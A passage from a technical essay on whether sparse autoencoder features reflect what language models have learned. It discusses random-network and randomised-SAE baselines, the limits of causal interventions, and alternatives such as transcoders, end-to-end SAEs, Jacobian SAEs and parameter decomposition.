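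In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model, so the difference seems to shrink as models grow.

*SAEBench* makes a similar comparison with more measures. It uses two sets of TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents, one for the trained Pythia-1B and one for the same model before training. The table combines the results of the two studies.

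| Measure | Trained compared with random network |
|---|---|
| AutoInterp, recognising marked tokens | Overlap in the largest model, lower for random in the smallest |
| AutoInterp, recognising which texts activate a latent | Slightly higher for trained |
| Explained variance | Broadly similar |
| Classifying texts with a few latents | Clearly higher for trained |
| Removing a bias from a classifier | Clearly higher for trained |
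| Damaging one class without the others | Higher for random |
| Variety of tokens that activate a latent | Rises with depth only for trained |

Chanin found the two measures that involve removing latents unreliable, so the advantage for trained networks on one and the reversal on the other should both be treated as weak evidence. *SAEBench* also warns that scores designed to compare SAEs for one model may mislead when the models differ.

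Classification with a few latents is therefore the most convincing of the benchmark scores that separate the two networks. Part of the difference comes from the activations themselves. A classifier using the whole activation vector was right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the random one, so a lot of information about the text passes through even an untrained network.

Heap and colleagues suggest why SAEs find structure in random networks. If an input is a sum of sparse variables, x = Dz, multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

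Wx = (WD)z

Random weights turn the input into a sum of the same variables along new directions, so they preserve sparse structure already present. In small artificial tests, a random network with a ReLU also made its inputs easier to code sparsely, even when those inputs were Gaussian noise. In a transformer, every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector, even when that vector is random. A latent can therefore respond to one token, and a description such as "fires on the word 'house'" is easy to verify.

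They therefore used entropy to measure how a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as latents became less tied to particular words, but stayed low in the random networks. It was also high throughout the control, where latents meant nothing, so high entropy indicates an abstract concept only when the latent also has an accurate description.

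Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average AutoInterp score does not show that an SAE has found learned features. They do not conclude that SAEs for trained models find nothing more than SAEs for random ones. A latent's absence from random networks would not prove that a trained model uses it, either. For example, a latent that responded to "giraffe", its plural and its French translation would not be one of the fifty variables, but it would still be missing from a random version of the drawing network because it would need trained layers to bring those words together.

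### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. If an SAE with random atoms scores as well as an ordinary one, a high score doesn't show that the atoms are features.

The first experiments used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them present at a time. Each SAE had the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in text, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

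By the formula from compressed sensing, these data need about 101 dimensions, almost exactly the number they have. The test is therefore close to the theoretical limit and may be harder than recovering features from a language model. TopK succeeded when the frequencies were equal, which shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features.

For the main experiment they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. The first kept its atoms fixed at random directions. The second kept the encoder's weights fixed, so each latent responded to a random direction and training could adjust only its threshold and atom. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each atom move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

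| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy with one latent | Accuracy with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 84.9% | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | 78.5% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 0.728 |
| Fixed atoms | 57.0% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 0.554 |
| Fixed encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 73.1% | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on AutoInterp, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones and that current scores are not enough to show that features are meaningful.

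"Match" overstates some of these results. The study's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each score, and no single version did well on all of them. In 30 comparisons across several layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at classifying with one latent in 21, and at causal editing in 20. With only three seeds, even a non-significant difference may be real.

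The soft-frozen atoms are also only partly random. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting direction, so up to 36% of its squared length can be learned. The encoder is trained as usual, and AutoInterp depends only on when a latent fires, so a high AutoInterp score for this version is unsurprising. The relevant control for AutoInterp is the version with a fixed encoder, in which only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

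Tightening the limit partly supports this reading. When atoms had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with their starting directions, so that training could determine at most 10% of their squared length, explained variance fell to 69.1% and accuracy with one latent fell to 63.7%. Guessing gives 50%, so the trained SAE's advantage over guessing was about 60% larger than the constrained SAE's. The causal editing score fell only from 0.720 to 0.681, so it hardly depends on whether an SAE learned its atoms.

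### What an intervention can establish

A good editing score for nearly random atoms is surprising, because researchers often treat interventions as the best evidence that a model uses a latent. In an intervention, they zero a latent, increase it or copy its activity from another input, and observe what the model does next. For a small change of size α along an atom d, the effect on an output is approximately

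α (g · d)

where g is the direction in which the activation would have to move to raise that output fastest. An effect shows that d has some component along g, meaning that the later layers respond to something in the atom. Correlation between a latent and a concept cannot show this, so interventions do add information.

But many atoms have a component along g. In the drawing network, adding the atom for "giraffe" shifts all fifty attributes to a giraffe's values, and the network draws a giraffe. The intervention succeeds even though the network has no variable for "giraffe". A more informative test would change one attribute at a time, or combine attributes that no animal in the data has together. If the network draws a coherent animal with a giraffe's neck and an elephant's skin, it is computing with attributes rather than species.

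The editing test used by Korznikov and colleagues illustrates the problem of selection. It replaces some of the latent activities for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language its people speak. Training determines which latents to replace. With tens of thousands of atoms, some subset can probably change the country without changing the language, even if no single atom represents either. A high score therefore shows that the dictionary as a whole separates the two pieces of information.

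An intervention can also work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant in the model. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed that changing the activations within a chosen subspace can have exactly the intended effect on behaviour in this way.

An example with three neurons shows how. On input x, their activities are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is therefore x, all of it from the third neuron. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second would have an effect but is always silent. Suppose we take the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, and replace the activation's component along it with the component from another input, x′. This adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two neurons. The output becomes 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, exactly as if this direction carried the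 variable, even though neither of its neurons normally contributes to the output.

SAEs are less prone to this illusion than methods that search for a direction with a desired effect. Activations do not vary along the silent neuron, so including it in an atom would not improve the reconstruction. An SAE trained on this layer would learn the atom (1, 0, 1), scaled to length one. Removing that atom removes the output, so it passes a causal test, but half of its squared length lies along a neuron with no effect. Passing the test therefore shows only that the model uses some part of the atom.

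A researcher can learn more by intervening on parts of an atom. In their study of absorption, Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the atom for "short". This identified which component the model was using, which zeroing the whole latent could not do.

### Including the computation in the objective

If the trouble is that the loss ignores what the model does with its activations, a natural remedy is to change the loss. A transcoder replaces the reconstruction of a layer with a prediction of what the layer computes. For a feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, its loss is

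‖block(x) − Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ − c‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where the activities zᵢ come from the block's input x. Structure in x that the block ignores no longer reduces the loss. In the example with three neurons, a transcoder trained to predict the output would have no reason to represent the first neuron. It could still represent structure in the block's output that later layers ignore.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders for language models in 2024 and found them about as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. Evidence from random baselines suggests that such good scores do not establish whether the latents belong to the model. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders but note that the same restrictions would apply.

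Training an end-to-end SAE takes account of everything after the layer, because it inserts the reconstruction into the model and penalises the resulting change in predictions, instead of or in addition to the squared error. Braun and colleagues found that such SAEs preserved GPT-2's performance with fewer active latents than ordinary SAEs. Taking account of the output also removed nearly all of the redundant cluster of latents that Shi and colleagues reported. These results suggest that ordinary SAEs use some latents to represent variation that hardly affects the model's predictions, which is possible according to the sceptical argument.

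Neither objective solves the problem of units. In the coloured-shapes example, separate and combined latents both reproduce the activation exactly, so the model's output is the same with either, and the sparsity penalty still favours the combinations. An end-to-end SAE for the drawing network could learn latents for animals, as an ordinary one would.

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train Jacobian SAEs in pairs, one on the input of a feed-forward block and the other on its output. The loss penalises connections between the two sets of latents, measured by the derivative of each output latent with respect to each input latent. This encourages each output latent to depend on only a few input latents, which is closer to the Apollo post's definition of a model's features as those that give a simple graph. They found the connections could be made sparser in trained language models than in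 randomised copies, so the measure detects something that models learn.

But counting connections one input at a time does not always identify the right units. For a blue square, separate colour and shape latents each affect one output, and a combined latent affects both, so there are two connections either way. Over all inputs, the separate latents need four connections to the two colour and two shape outputs, while the combined latents need eight.

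Parameter decomposition tries to write a model's weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed on any one input. Regularities that the model has not learned are not in its weights, so this method avoids the problem of unused structure. The drawback is that a model has far more weights than activations. Apollo's first version of the method, published in 2025, recovered the known mechanisms of small artificial networks.

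The Apollo post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* lists transcoders, end-to-end SAEs and related methods as partial remedies, but expresses doubt that the basic version of any public technique handles all the post's examples. A comment on the post adds that we cannot learn what a model's variables mean from its weights alone. Even if we understood every weight of a classifier that separates A from B, we could not tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The analysis therefore has to use data at some point, even if the data do not determine the units.

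Researchers can measure how much the data contribute. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero. It scores descriptions of individual weights on held-out text, then checks how much each weight's score depends on the sample of text. Real differences between weights accounted for 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models, but barely half in an ordinary pretrained model. Correcting for this made the ordinary model's weights look even less interpretable. Applied to SAE latents, the same check could show how much of a latent's apparent meaning stays the same when the text changes.
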